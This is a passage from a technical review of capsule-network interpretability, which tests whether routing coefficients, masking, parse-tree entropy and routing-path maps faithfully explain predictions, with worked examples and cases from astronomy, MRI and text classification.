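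In the digit and letter networks, all these methods examine class capsules. The MNIST network's ten class capsules hold 160 numbers, whereas its 1,152 primary capsules hold 9,216. The decoder receives no direct input from the primary capsules, so changing one of their numbers affects the drawing only after routing has combined that capsule's votes with those of all the others. Knowing what every number in the class capsules stands for would not show whether a given primary capsule represents a stroke, a loop or nothing that has a name.

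## Do routing coefficients show which capsules decided the answer?

A decoded class capsule can describe the digit the network found, but it doesn't show which of the 1,152 primary capsules led to that answer. The routing coefficients seem to show this, because each one links one lower capsule to one parent for a given image.

In 2018 Shahroudnejad and colleagues claimed that routing coefficients already explain a capsule network's answer. Explanation methods for ordinary networks often need a second calculation that runs backwards from the answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. Shahroudnejad and colleagues argued that capsule networks don't need this backward pass, because routing raises the coefficients of the capsules responsible for a class and lowers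 those of irrelevant capsules towards zero. They called the result a "relevance path by agreement".

They illustrated the idea with a face detector that has five lower capsules for parts of the face. If all five have long vectors but the face capsule's vector is short, the explanation would be that the parts are all there but their poses do not fit together. This would be valuable because few methods can explain why a network did *not* find something.

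The face detector is only an illustration, however. In their experiments, described in the previous section, Shahroudnejad and colleagues examined only the class capsules. They did not trace a path through the coefficients or check whether the capsules on it affected the answer.

They also describe the coefficients as summing to 1 over the lower capsules that feed a parent, whereas in the 2017 procedure each lower capsule's coefficients sum to 1 over its parents. A coefficient of 0.3 therefore means that a lower capsule assigns 30% of its total routing weight to that parent, not that it supplies 30% of what the parent receives. When routing starts on an MNIST image, every coefficient is 0.1, and the coefficients for each class capsule sum to 115.2.

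### What a coefficient leaves out

Each primary capsule's routing coefficients sum to 1, even if the capsule detected nothing. If its pose vector is zero, all its votes are zero, so it adds nothing to any class. Its agreement with every digit capsule is also zero, so its ten coefficients stay at 0.1. A capsule with long votes that agree equally well with all ten digit capsules ends up with the same coefficients, but it may add a great deal to every class.

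EM routing has the same weakness. Its coefficients don't include the lower capsule's activation, so in a list of them an inactive capsule counts as much as an active one.

A coefficient also reflects agreement with one parent relative to the others, so it can rise even if agreement is poor with all of them, as C's coefficient for J did in the first section's worked example.

### Splitting a parent's input exactly

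The routing equations do allow an exact account of where a parent's input came from. Let $\mathbf{d}_j$ be the direction of the parent's summed input, as a vector of length 1:

$$\mathbf{d}_j = \frac{\mathbf{s}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert}.$$

The length of any vector equals its scalar product with its own direction. Since $\mathbf{s}_j$ is a sum of weighted votes, its length is a sum too:

$$\lVert\mathbf{s}_j\rVert = \mathbf{s}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\big(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\big).$$

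Each term is the contribution of one lower capsule:

$$r_{ij} = c_{ij}\,\big(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\big).$$

A capsule's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the part of its vote that points in the parent's direction. A capsule that detected nothing contributes zero, whatever its coefficient, and one whose vote points against the parent's direction contributes a negative amount. The contributions add up to the length of the parent's input, which determines the parent's activation. The calculation needs no backward pass, so this part of the 2018 claim holds. EM routing would need a different formula because its activations depend on how tightly the votes cluster.

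In the worked example, J's summed input has length 1.345 after the second pass, with contributions of 0.575 from A, 0.575 from B and 0.195 from C. After the third pass, the length is 1.587, and the contributions are 0.707, 0.707 and 0.174. C's coefficient for J rose from 0.512 to 0.525 between the two passes, but its contribution fell because the votes of A and B had gained weight and turned J's direction further away from C's vote.

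After the third pass, C contributes more to K than to J, even though its coefficient for J is higher. Its coefficients are 0.525 for J and 0.475 for K, but its vote for K points exactly along K's direction, so it contributes 0.475 to K and only 0.174 to J. A parse tree built from the strongest coefficients would attach C to J, and a reader who relied on the coefficients would wrongly count C among the capsules that favoured J over K.

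Running more passes sharpens the coefficients but doesn't correct this. After ten passes, the coefficient to J is 0.998 for both A and B and 0.654 for C, but C still contributes more to K (0.346) than to J (0.203).

### What happens when a capsule is removed

Even an exact split doesn't show what would have happened without a given capsule. If we set one capsule's pose to zero and rerun the network, the parent's direction changes, and so do the remaining capsules' coefficients. The table shows the effect on the worked example after three passes. The third column gives the fall in J's input if the other coefficients could be held fixed, and the fourth gives the fall when routing runs again from the start.

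| Capsule removed | Its contribution to J | Fall in J's input, coefficients fixed | Fall in J's input, routing repeated | New lengths of J and K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.716 and 0.184 |
| A | 0.707 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.333 and 0.333 |
| C | 0.174 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.693 and 0 |

Removing A takes more away from J than A contributed. B's vote for J agreed with A's, which raised B's coefficient for J to 0.749. Without A, B's votes match J and K equally well, so its coefficient stays at 0.5 and the two parents tie. A therefore influenced the answer partly through B, which a list of separate contributions cannot show.

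C is the opposite case. It contributed 0.174 to J, but removing it lowers J by less than half that amount. K, which depended entirely on C, falls to zero. J's lead over K grows from 0.532 to 0.693, so C contributed positively to the winning class but narrowed its lead.

Answering a question such as "which capsules decided that this is a 7?" requires a masking test, which sets chosen capsules to zero and measures how the output changes.

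### Masking the capsules with the least decisive coefficients

In *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, Bondarenko and colleagues first checked whether activations alone could identify the important capsules in their EM-routing network for MNIST. For each class, they recorded the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of every capsule type's activation over the test images. The class capsules differed clearly from one digit to another, as they are trained to, but in the earlier layers the averages looked much the same for all ten digits. They concluded that activations alone are a poor basis for explaining the network's predictions.

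They ran the training images through the network and averaged each routing coefficient from the last pass over all the images. They then ranked the lower capsules by the variance of their average coefficients across parents. They reasoned that a capsule whose coefficients favour a few parents should influence the result more than one with similar coefficients for every parent, whose output is not clearly routed to any of them.

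For each layer, they kept only the top-ranked input capsules and masked the rest, trying every cut-off. In the last two layers, the top half restored nearly all the accuracy. In the first layer, accuracy rose more gradually, which they attributed to low-level features that many higher capsules share. They then chose a cut-off for each layer and tested all the combinations. The chosen cut-offs kept 5,398, 668 and 217 inputs, masking about 14%, 42% and 58% respectively.

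The full network had an accuracy of 97%. Masking some of the capsules in any single layer left it at 96% or 97%. Masking the last two layers together lowered it to 92%, and masking all three, which removed about a fifth of all the capsules, lowered it to 91%. The last two masks together reduced accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because each layer can make up for a gap in the other only while it is intact itself.

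Bondarenko and colleagues describe this as a good first step towards finding the critical routing paths, but they don't compare their mask with a random one of the same size. If a network can lose a random fifth of its capsules and still reach 91%, the ranking has identified nothing. The network may well have many capsules to spare. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, removed 85.5% of the weights of a 2017-type network during training without reducing its accuracy on MNIST. Unlike a network masked after training, theirs could adapt as weights were removed, but the result does show that MNIST needs far fewer connections than these networks have.

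The ranking itself also has a flaw, because it averages over images before it measures variance. Imagine a capsule just below the class capsules that always gives 0.91 to the correct digit and 0.01 to each of the other nine. No capsule could be more informative. But if the ten digits are equally common, its average coefficient for every digit is

$$\frac{0.91 + 9\times 0.01}{10} = 0.1,$$

so its variance is zero and it comes last in the ranking. A capsule that sends most of its budget to the 7 whatever the image shows would come near the top. The measure rewards a fixed preference, whereas an explanation of one answer needs to find the capsules that responded to this image. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest ranking capsules separately for each class, which would remove part of the problem.

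### Forward and backward paths

Tawalbeh and Oramas tested two ways of selecting capsules by their routing coefficients. The forward path collects the coefficients for all classes, discards those of 0.4 or less, and selects the capsules with the highest remaining values, regardless of class. The backward path selects the capsules with the highest coefficients for the class that the network predicted. Despite the name, it involves no backward pass through the network.

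Both paths also include detectors from the first convolutional layer, which Tawalbeh and Oramas ranked by average output. They raised the number of units kept step by step and chose the smallest number that gave the best accuracy on validation images. For MNIST and SVHN, the set of house numbers, they kept 35 convolutional detectors and 10 units in the primary capsule layer. They then set everything else to zero and measured accuracy on test images. CelebA, in the table below, is a set of face photographs that the networks classified as male or female.

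| Routing and dataset | All units | Forward path | Backward path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, MNIST | 99.1% | 95.1% | 78.5% |
| Dynamic, SVHN | 91.0% | 88.3% | 87.2% |
| Dynamic, CelebA | 92.0% | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| Dynamic, CIFAR-10 | 84.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| EM, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| EM, SVHN | 80.0% | 78.9% | 78.7% |
| EM, CelebA | 85.7% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| EM, CIFAR-10 | 72.2% | 65.0% | 71.2% |

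A few units are evidently enough for much of the classification. On MNIST, the digits decoded from these units were incomplete but still recognisable. On SVHN, neighbouring digits in the background mostly disappeared from the decoded images. Like the previous test, this one did not compare the selected units with random ones. That matters most for EM routing, where keeping only the selected paths reduced accuracy so little that almost any selection might have done as well. The accuracies also reflect two kinds of selection, because average output, not routing, determined which of the 256 convolutional detectors were kept in the 2017 network.

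If the coefficients for the predicted class identified the capsules that decided the answer, the backward path should preserve the answer best. With dynamic routing, it did worse than the forward path on three of the four datasets, by almost 17 points on MNIST. Tawalbeh and Oramas found that the forward path also did better on MNIST and SVHN when they masked only the capsule layer, so the convolutional detectors do not explain the difference.

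The threshold of 0.4 may be part of the reason. With ten classes and three passes, a vote of length 1 can hardly get a coefficient above 0.45, so capsules over the threshold tend to have long votes as well as clearly favor one class. The forward path therefore selects partly by vote length, which a coefficient does not otherwise reflect. The threshold cannot work this way on CelebA because, with only two classes, every capsule gives at least 0.5 to one of them, even if it detected nothing.

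### Why did accuracy rise on CIFAR-10?

With dynamic routing on CIFAR-10, switching off most of the network raised its accuracy from 84.3% to more than 99%, which is very odd. Tawalbeh and Oramas report the rise without explaining it. Removing distracting capsules might help a little, but *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* reports only 90.8% on CIFAR-10 for DeepCaps, a much deeper capsule network. The full network also scored higher on validation images (93.6%) than on test images (84.3%), whereas the masked backward path scored 99.9% on both.

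One possible explanation is that the choice of units revealed the class. Suppose the researchers select ten units for each class, then test every picture of a bird with a mask that keeps only the bird units. Those units send most of their routing weight to the bird capsule, so the network may answer "bird" for almost any picture. This would require choosing masks by the true labels, because masks based on the network's own predictions would mostly reproduce its errors and keep the accuracy near 84%.

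Some of the other findings are consistent with a leak. Tawalbeh and Oramas did select units class by class when they compared classes, and on CIFAR-10 the selections hardly overlapped. Birds and cats shared the most units, with only two in common. On MNIST, 1 and 7 shared four of their ten units, so an MNIST mask would reveal less about the class. But the two CelebA classes shared no units, and there the masks lowered accuracy. The paper also does not make clear whether the masks behind these accuracies varied by class. A leak is therefore one hypothesis, and an error in the evaluation is another. Testing each picture with the mask of a wrong class would help to decide, because accuracy should collapse if the mask carries the answer. Until someone settles this, the CIFAR-10 figures are not evidence that the coefficients pick out the right capsules.

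### Counting parse trees

Renzulli and colleagues looked at whether the coefficients form a pattern that a person could follow, instead of switching capsules off. In a well-trained network, the coefficients typically have similar values, and too many capsules are active at once for a reader to make out a tree.

To measure the problem, they rounded each coefficient to one of a few evenly spaced levels, using the smallest number of levels that did not reduce accuracy. Eleven were enough on MNIST. They then took the rounded coefficients from all the primary capsules to the predicted class and wrote them out as a string, which they treated as the image's parse tree. Two images have the same tree only if the whole string matches. For each class $j$, with $P(t)$ as the share of its images that have tree $t$, they computed the entropy

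$$H_j = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t),$$

and averaged it over the classes. If all the images of a digit share one tree, the entropy is 0. If they divide equally between two trees, it is 1. A thousand images with a thousand different trees would give 9.97.

MNIST has about a thousand test images per digit, and the ordinary network's average entropy was 9.53, close to the maximum for that many images. In one trained network, the 10,000 test images produced 8,147 different trees. Most images had a tree of their own, so the trees could not be read as recurring arrangements of parts.

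Renzulli and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Once the class capsules have the right lengths, the loss hardly changes with the weights, so nothing pushes the coefficients towards 0 or 1. Many different sets of coefficients give an equally low loss. More routing passes would push them towards a single parent, but this reduces accuracy in all except small networks.

Their remedy, routing entropy minimisation (REM), works indirectly, because training cannot easily minimise the entropy itself: rounding has no useful gradient. They prune the network as it trains, using an update rule for each weight $\theta$:

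$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,G\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right] - \lambda\,\theta\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}\right|\right).$$

The term with $\eta$ is an ordinary training step, where $G$ is whichever optimiser is used. The term with $\lambda$ shrinks the weight towards zero, most strongly where the loss barely depends on it.

On MNIST, the average entropy fell from 9.53 to 4.16 with 85.5% of the weights removed, and accuracy stayed at 99.56%. The number of trees fell from 957 to 9 for the digit 9 and from 968 to 310 for the digit 8. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the entropy fell from 8.64 to 4.80, and on CIFAR-10 it fell from 6.26 to 4.15, both without loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of photographs, the entropy fell from 5.18 to 3.15, but accuracy also fell, from 58.5% to 54.0%.

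Renzulli and colleagues also superimposed all the images that shared a tree. In some trees for the digit 0, the zeros had a similar rotation or position, and in trees for 7 and 9, the digits had a similar local part. So the remaining trees do group images that look alike.

### Are fewer trees truer trees?

Low entropy means that routing varies little from image to image, which is also true of an untrained network. After one epoch of training, the MNIST network had an entropy of only 1.83 because nearly all its coefficients were still close to 0.1. If routing runs for a single pass, every coefficient keeps its starting value. Every image then has the same tree, so the entropy is exactly zero even though the tree contains no information.

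The same can happen in a fully trained network. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks*, Renzulli's doctoral thesis, extended the method to several other designs, including Efficient-CapsNet, which replaces the routing loop with a single attention step. On CIFAR-10, Efficient-CapsNet's entropy was 0.25 before pruning and 0.005 after, by far the lowest in the comparison. Renzulli explains that on all but simple datasets, this network's coefficients collapse to similar values and do not build a proper parse tree.

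Pruning can also produce uniformity in a less interesting way. If it reduces the matrix between capsule $i$ and parent $j$ to zero, that vote is zero for every image and its score never moves from zero. The coefficient does not vanish, however:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}}.$$

If pruning removes all ten of a capsule's matrices, each of its coefficients is 0.1 for every image. The capsule then adds the same symbol to every string, so the strings match more often even though the capsule has no influence. Pruning useless capsules makes a network easier to read, but a tree built from coefficients still shows links that contribute nothing alongside those that contribute something. Using rounded contributions instead would set the links that contribute nothing to zero.

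Some results in the thesis help to separate the effect of fewer trees from the effect of pruning. In one experiment, networks were trained on shifted MNIST digits and tested on affNIST, which contains digits with small random distortions. In fully trained networks, pruning raised accuracy from 83.1% to 85.2% and lowered the entropy from 8.45 to 5.93. In networks whose training stopped early, it raised accuracy by more, from 77.9% to 81.8%, while the entropy barely changed, from 8.64 to 8.45. On photographs of toys from new elevations, pruning halved the 2017 design's entropy, from 5.01 to 2.47, and left accuracy about the same, at 77.0% against 77.4%. These figures show no link between lower entropy and better accuracy on unfamiliar views, though we might expect one if a smaller set of trees captured the real structure of objects better.

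Low entropy also conflicts with readable pose vectors. Renzulli and colleagues removed the decoder for their main experiments. When they trained the network with one, as in the 2017 design, most of the gain on MNIST disappeared. The thesis reports that pruning lowered entropy only from 9.88 to 9.40. The researchers suggest that the decoder makes the class capsules encode richer information about each image. As a partial solution, they froze a pruned, low-entropy network and then trained a decoder on top of it. Changing one number in a pose vector still altered the decoder's drawings smoothly, so few trees and informative poses can coexist, at least on MNIST.

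None of these experiments removed the capsules in a tree to see whether the answer changed. Entropy describes a whole dataset, but a faithful explanation has to match what the network computed for one image. If all the 9s had the same tree, that tree might describe how the network handles 9s in general, but it could not explain why the network classified one badly written 9 as a 4.

### Routing weights as explanations of text

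*iCapsNets* (Wang, Hu and Ji, 2020) also uses routing coefficients to pick out the words behind a text classifier's decision. The classifier first turns every run of a few neighbouring words into a vector. An attention layer then forms 32 primary capsules, each a weighted sum of these phrase vectors with its own weights. Dynamic routing connects the primary capsules to one capsule for each topic. On AG's News, a set of news stories in four topics, the classifier was 93.0% accurate, compared with 92.8% for the best of the other models in the comparison.

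Wang and colleagues explain a prediction by tracing the largest weights back through the network. They select the primary capsules with the highest routing coefficients for the predicted topic, then the phrases with the highest attention weights for each of those capsules. Selecting two capsules and two phrases for each gives an explanation of four phrases. They treat words that occur in several of these phrases as more important.

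One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a story about American swimmers missing the cut in an Olympic race. The dataset labels it "World", but the network predicted "Sports". Another is a question about why cancers spread to bone, which is labeled "Science & Mathematics" but which the network classified as "Health". Wang and colleagues judge that the extracted words justify the predictions well, including the wrong ones.

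They also use the method to describe the primary capsules in general. For every test document, they note which capsule has the largest coefficient for the predicted topic and which phrase that capsule weights most heavily. Each topic relied on only a few capsules, and each of these capsules gets a provisional meaning from its most frequent words.

The explanations look sensible, but that is weak evidence that they are faithful. Most phrases in a story about an Olympic race would seem like good reasons to call it sport, whichever capsules decided the answer. Wang and colleagues did not test whether deleting the chosen phrases changed the prediction.

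Both kinds of weight can mislead in the way described above. The attention weights within a capsule sum to 1 over the phrases, so some phrase always gets the highest weight, even when nothing in the text suits the capsule. Wang and colleagues recognise a similar problem with the coefficients. They note that when a capsule's coefficients are nearly equal across topics, either its length is close to zero or it has captured a meaning that doesn't help with classification.

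In their network a capsule with a length of zero can even have a large coefficient. The vote is

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_j\,\mathbf{u}_i + \mathbf{b}_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf{b}_{ij}$ is a learned constant that the 2017 design does not have. If $\mathbf{u}_i$ is zero, the capsule still casts the vote $\mathbf{b}_{ij}$, the same one for every text, and routing may reward it for agreeing with the others. The explanation would then list phrases from a capsule whose vote owed nothing to any of them.

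The contribution formula extends to this case. If phrase $n$ has the vector $\mathbf{p}_n^i$ and the attention weight $\alpha_n^i$ in capsule $i$, its contribution to topic $j$ through that capsule is

$$c_{ij}\,\alpha_n^i\,\big(\mathbf{W}_j\,\mathbf{p}_n^i\big)\cdot\mathbf{d}_j,$$

multiplied by a common factor if the network squashes the primary capsule. The constant adds a separate term, $c_{ij}\,\mathbf{b}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$, which belongs to no phrase. Ranking phrases by this quantity would at least remove those with no influence on the topic's score. To find out which phrases the answer depended on, one would still have to delete them, run the classifier again, and compare the result with deleting the same number of phrases at random.

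## Which parts of the image did a capsule respond to?

A list of important capsules is little use to someone who doesn't know what those capsules detect, so researchers often turn it into a map of the image, with bright areas marking the regions that counted towards an answer. This works because each of the lowest capsules belongs to a particular place in the image, which Sabour and colleagues call place-coding. If a capsule has a coefficient of 0.6 for the digit 7, we can draw that value at the capsule's place in the image.

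*Interpreting capsule networks for image classification by routing path visualization* (Bhullar, Czomko and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a general method. The work began as Bhullar's 2020 master's thesis at the University of Guelph. Bondarenko and colleagues note that the thesis examined both the intermediate and the final capsules of a convolutional capsule network based on the 2017 design. According to the 2025 article, the resulting maps show how much of each image region is routed to each capsule. The networks learn only from images and class labels, without any marking of where the object is.

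### Following the coefficients back to the image

With only two capsule layers, each primary capsule has a coefficient for the class, and those coefficients make up the map. In a deeper network, a primary capsule reaches the class through several intermediate capsules. The simplest calculation that fits Bhullar and colleagues' description multiplies the coefficients along each path and adds up the products. Let $R_i^k$ be the share of capsule $i$ that ends up at class capsule $k$. In the layer just below the classes, this share is the coefficient itself, $R_i^k = c_{ik}$. In each layer further down, it is

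$$R_h^k = \sum_i c_{hi}\,R_i^k,$$

where the sum runs over the parents $i$ of capsule $h$.

Suppose a primary capsule's coupling coefficients are 0.8 for an intermediate capsule P and 0.2 for another, Q. P's coefficients are 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and Q's are 0.3 for "dog" and 0.7 for "cat". The primary capsule's share for "dog" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and its share for "cat" is 0.22. The two shares sum to 1 because each capsule's coefficients do. Starting the calculation from P instead of "dog" would give a map for P, which might help a researcher work out what P detects.

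In a convolutional capsule layer, each parent receives votes only from a small window of positions, such as 3 by 3, so a capsule near the left edge has no direct link to parents on the right. The sum for each capsule covers only the parents whose windows include that capsule. The final step spreads each primary capsule's share over the patch of pixels that can affect it and averages the shares where patches overlap.

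The size of the patches limits how sharp the map can be. In the MNIST network, two 9 by 9 convolutions come before the primary capsules, so each one depends on a 17 by 17 pixel patch, which covers more than a third of the 28 by 28 image. Neighbouring capsules have patches offset by only two pixels. A map can show that the upper left of a digit mattered, but it can't separate two thin strokes that are side by side. Smaller filters in the early layers would allow finer maps.

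Multiplying coefficients also gives full weight to capsules that detected nothing. On a blank background, a two-class network would give each class a share of 0.5, which could look like moderate support for both. Extra layers can shrink the difference between the classes' shares. If P had split its budget 0.6 to 0.4 in favour of "dog" and Q had done the reverse, the primary capsule's share for "dog" would have been only 0.56, although it gave 0.8 of its budget to P.

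Renzulli's thesis, *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks*, deals with blank areas by including capsule length. For the predicted class $j$, the map's value at grid position $(m,n)$ is

$$E_{(m,n)} = \frac{1}{O}\sum_{o}\lVert\mathbf{u}_{(m,n,o)}\rVert\;\tilde{c}_{(m,n,o),j},$$

where $O$ is the number of capsule types at each position and $\tilde{c}$ is the coefficient rounded to one of a few levels. A capsule of length zero now adds nothing. The computer then enlarges this coarse grid to the size of the image. This method needs a grid, so for networks whose upper capsules have no positions, Renzulli draws a diagram of nodes and links instead.

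Renzulli used these maps to compare pruned and unpruned networks, judging the differences by eye. On photographs of cats and dogs, the pruned network's maps were bright mainly on features of the animal, and people and cages were fainter than in the unpruned network's maps. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the pruned network's maps concentrated more on objects such as a chain saw or a French horn and less on trees and hands. The difference was less noticeable on smallNORB, the photographs of toys, which have simpler content.

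The formula still omits the direction of the vote. A capsule with a long pose adds brightness even if its vote points away from the class capsule's output. Pose length can also dominate the maps. With two classes, each capsule's coefficients for "cat" and "dog" sum to 1, so the two maps add up to a map of average pose length. If most coefficients are close to 0.5, the cat and dog maps will look almost the same, and both will mainly show where the capsules are active. Subtracting one map from the other would show how much of the pattern is specific to the predicted class.

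### Light echoes and bright stars

The earliest published use of routing path visualization was in astronomy. When a star explodes, some of its light reflects off dust in space and reaches Earth long after the explosion has faded. Astronomers search for these light echoes by subtracting an earlier image of the sky from a later one. Echoes are extremely rare, so people had to look through thousands of nearly empty images.

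*A package for the automated classification of images containing supernova light echoes* (Bhullar, Ali and Welch, 2021) describes ALED (Automated Light Echo Detection), a program that uses a capsule network to find images containing light echoes and routing maps to show where in each of those images the echo might be. ALED classified about 90% of its test images correctly. Among more than 13,000 images, it found some echoes that people had overlooked.

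The researchers also tested how well the maps alone could distinguish 175 image crops that contained an echo from 175 that didn't. With a threshold on the brightness of the map's pixels, they found 44 of the echoes and had no false alarms. A strict threshold makes sense in a search for something so rare, because even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 130 useless candidates in 13,000 images. Zero false alarms in 175 crops is encouraging, but by the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3/175, or 1.7%.

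This count tests whether a bright map goes with an echo, not whether the bright pixels caused the network's answer. Bhullar, Ali and Welch judged the maps' positions by eye, including when they compared their chosen network's maps with another candidate's.

Some of the errors came from bright stars, which leave artefacts in the subtracted images that can resemble an echo. A routing map shows an astronomer which feature to inspect. The problem persisted when Mulyk (2024) adapted ALED to images from another telescope, the Dragonfly Telephoto Array, to look for echoes of the explosion that produced the Crab Nebula. Mulyk gave the network an extra input that masks likely false positives, including stars.

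For this kind of search, a map can be useful even if it isn't a faithful explanation. The astronomer has to check the candidate anyway, and the map saves time if it usually points to the right place. A map has to meet a stricter standard when someone uses it to decide whether to trust the network.

### A shortcut in brain scans

The Guelph team also trained capsule networks to classify brain tumours by type in MRI scans. Safdari (2026), in the university's published account *Showing AI's Work*, reports that the maps were bright on the tumour in some places, but also on the outline of the skull and on features related to the position of the slice. An MRI scan is a series of slices through the head, and some types of tumour may have appeared more often in certain slices of this dataset. If so, a network could partly guess the type from the slice.

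The skull outline and the slice position may be a single clue. The image isn't labeled with the slice's position, so the network can only infer it from visible anatomy, and the skull's size and shape change from slice to slice.

Measuring accuracy alone would probably not have revealed this shortcut, because it also works on test scans that have the same link between tumour type and slice. It would fail in a hospital that took its slices differently. The map gives the researchers a specific suspicion to investigate. It is also some evidence for the method, because a method that always highlighted whatever doctors consider important could not have produced it.

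But the finding doesn't prove that the map is faithful. The skull is a long, high-contrast edge, and convolutions respond strongly to edges. A routing map might be bright there because many capsules are active along the outline, even if they contribute equally to every tumour type. The network could plausibly be using the skull as a shortcut, but that disappointing explanation needs evidence beyond its plausibility, just as a reassuring one would.

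Researchers could test this suspicion by removing the skull from the test scans, removing an equally large area elsewhere for comparison, and seeing which change lowers accuracy more. They could also assemble test scans in which every tumour type appears equally often at each slice position. If accuracy falls sharply on these balanced scans, the network relied on position, regardless of what the map shows. If accuracy holds steady, the bright outline was misleading. Safdari's account includes no such experiment.

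Ayidzoe, Yongbin and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Interpretability of Capsule Network for Medical Image analysis*, made visualisations for a capsule network that classifies images of the digestive tract, and suggested that such outputs could increase practitioners' confidence in it. A convincing picture may well do that, and doctors may be tempted not to check it, but their confidence is justified only if the picture matches what the network computed.

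### How gradient maps work

Safdari reports that the Guelph team compared its routing maps with common methods for convolutional networks, including Grad-CAM. Czomko found the routing maps more detailed and said they could locate specific pixels or features where other methods might indicate only a general area. Bhullar and colleagues conclude that their maps can precisely locate the predicted class.

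The routing maps came from capsule networks and the Grad-CAM maps from convolutional ones, so the difference in detail could be due to the networks' layers as well as to the methods. A sharper map also doesn't necessarily show more accurately what the network responded to. Applying both methods to the same capsule network would be a fairer test, but several researchers have doubted that this is possible.

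Grad-CAM belongs to a family of methods based on gradients. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. The simplest of these methods, the saliency map, applies this to each pixel. If $S_j$ is the score of class $j$, which in a capsule network is the length of the class capsule, the map's value at pixel $(x,y)$ of image $I$ is

$$M_j(x,y) = \frac{\partial S_j}{\partial I(x,y)}.$$

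A large value means that a small change in the pixel's brightness would noticeably change the score. One backward pass computes all the values, using the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights.

Saliency maps are often speckled, because the gradient can change sharply between images that look the same. SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding random disturbances to the image many times and averaging the resulting maps:

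$$M_j^{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M_j(I + Z_n).$$

Each $Z_n$ is a separate sample of random noise. Averaging over the noisy copies tends to cancel features of the map that depend on exact pixel values, leaving those that appear across the copies.

Grad-CAM uses a late convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Such a layer has many feature maps, one for each detector. Let $A^q_{mn}$ be the output of detector $q$ at position $(m,n)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. Grad-CAM first gives each detector a single weight, the average gradient of the class score over all positions:

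$$\alpha_q = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{m,n}\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial A^q_{mn}}.$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps only the positive values:

$$G_{mn} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_q \alpha_q\,A^q_{mn}\Big).$$

Grad-CAM tends to highlight a general area because its map is coarse, often only 7 by 7 cells for a photograph, and the computer enlarges it to fit the image.

### Can Grad-CAM be applied to capsule networks?

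Gu (2021), in *Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition*, argued that saliency methods "cannot be trivially applied" to capsule networks because of their iterative routing. Gu replaced the routing with a form of attention that allows gradient-based explanations. Mansoori, Shahabodini and colleagues (2024), in *HistoSegCap*, also wrote that most methods designed for convolutional networks cannot easily be applied to capsule networks. But Tawalbeh and Oramas mention a capsule network for chest diseases whose designers presented Grad-CAM maps.

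Routing does not prevent anyone from computing a gradient. Every step of a pass has a derivative. Three passes are simply a longer chain of the same steps, and ordinary training already sends gradients through it. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* writes out the gradient for a capsule's weights, which has two parts. The same two parts appear when we ask how a small change in the votes affects a parent's summed input:

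$$d\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,d\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} + \sum_i \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\,dc_{ij}.$$

The first sum is the direct effect of the changed votes. The second arises because the changed votes also change the agreements, and therefore the routing coefficients.

The worked example with capsules A, B and C shows how much the second part can matter. Suppose all of one capsule's votes grow by 1%, and we measure the effect on the length of J's summed input after three passes. If the coefficients are held fixed, the effect is 1% of the capsule's contribution, defined in the previous section. If the coefficients can respond, the effect changes. The first two columns of figures in the table give the effect divided by the size of the change in votes, and the last repeats the result of removing the capsule and running routing again.

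| Capsule | Coefficients fixed | Coefficients respond | Fall in J's input when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.707 | 1.085 | 0.880 |
| C | 0.174 | 0.156 | 0.084 |

When A's votes grow, J's output moves closer to them, which raises the coefficients of both A and B for J. The full gradient includes this indirect effect, so it gives A about seven times as much weight as C, compared with four times when the coefficients are fixed. Neither figure predicts exactly what removing A would do, because a gradient describes only small changes.

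If a programmer treats the coefficients as constants during the backward pass, perhaps to save memory, the software will still produce a map, but it will omit the second sum without any warning. Two papers could therefore report different quantities under the same name, "Grad-CAM on a capsule network".

### What Grad-CAM loses

The difficulty specific to Grad-CAM is that it averages gradients across positions. Many convolutional networks average each feature map over the whole image before classifying. In these networks, a detector has the same effect on the score wherever it responds, so its gradient is the same at every position and averaging the gradients loses nothing.

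In the MNIST capsule network, each primary capsule has its own matrix for each digit, so the same detector output can support a 7 at the top of the image and count against it at the bottom. Suppose a detector outputs 0.8 at the top and 0.6 at the bottom, and the gradients of the class score there are +0.5 and −0.5. Grad-CAM averages these gradients to zero, so it leaves the detector out of the map. Multiplying each gradient by the output at the same position before averaging would give +0.4 at the top and −0.3 at the bottom. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore removes the relation between part and position that capsules were designed to capture.

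This is less of a problem in capsule networks that share their matrices between positions, but their routing coefficients can still differ from one position to another. Grad-CAM also needs feature maps laid out on a grid, so it works on the convolutional layers and the primary capsules, but not on the ten class capsules or any other layer without a grid.

A simple alternative is to skip the averaging and take the scalar product of each capsule's pose and its own gradient:

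$$g_i = \mathbf{u}_i\cdot\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial \mathbf{u}_i}.$$

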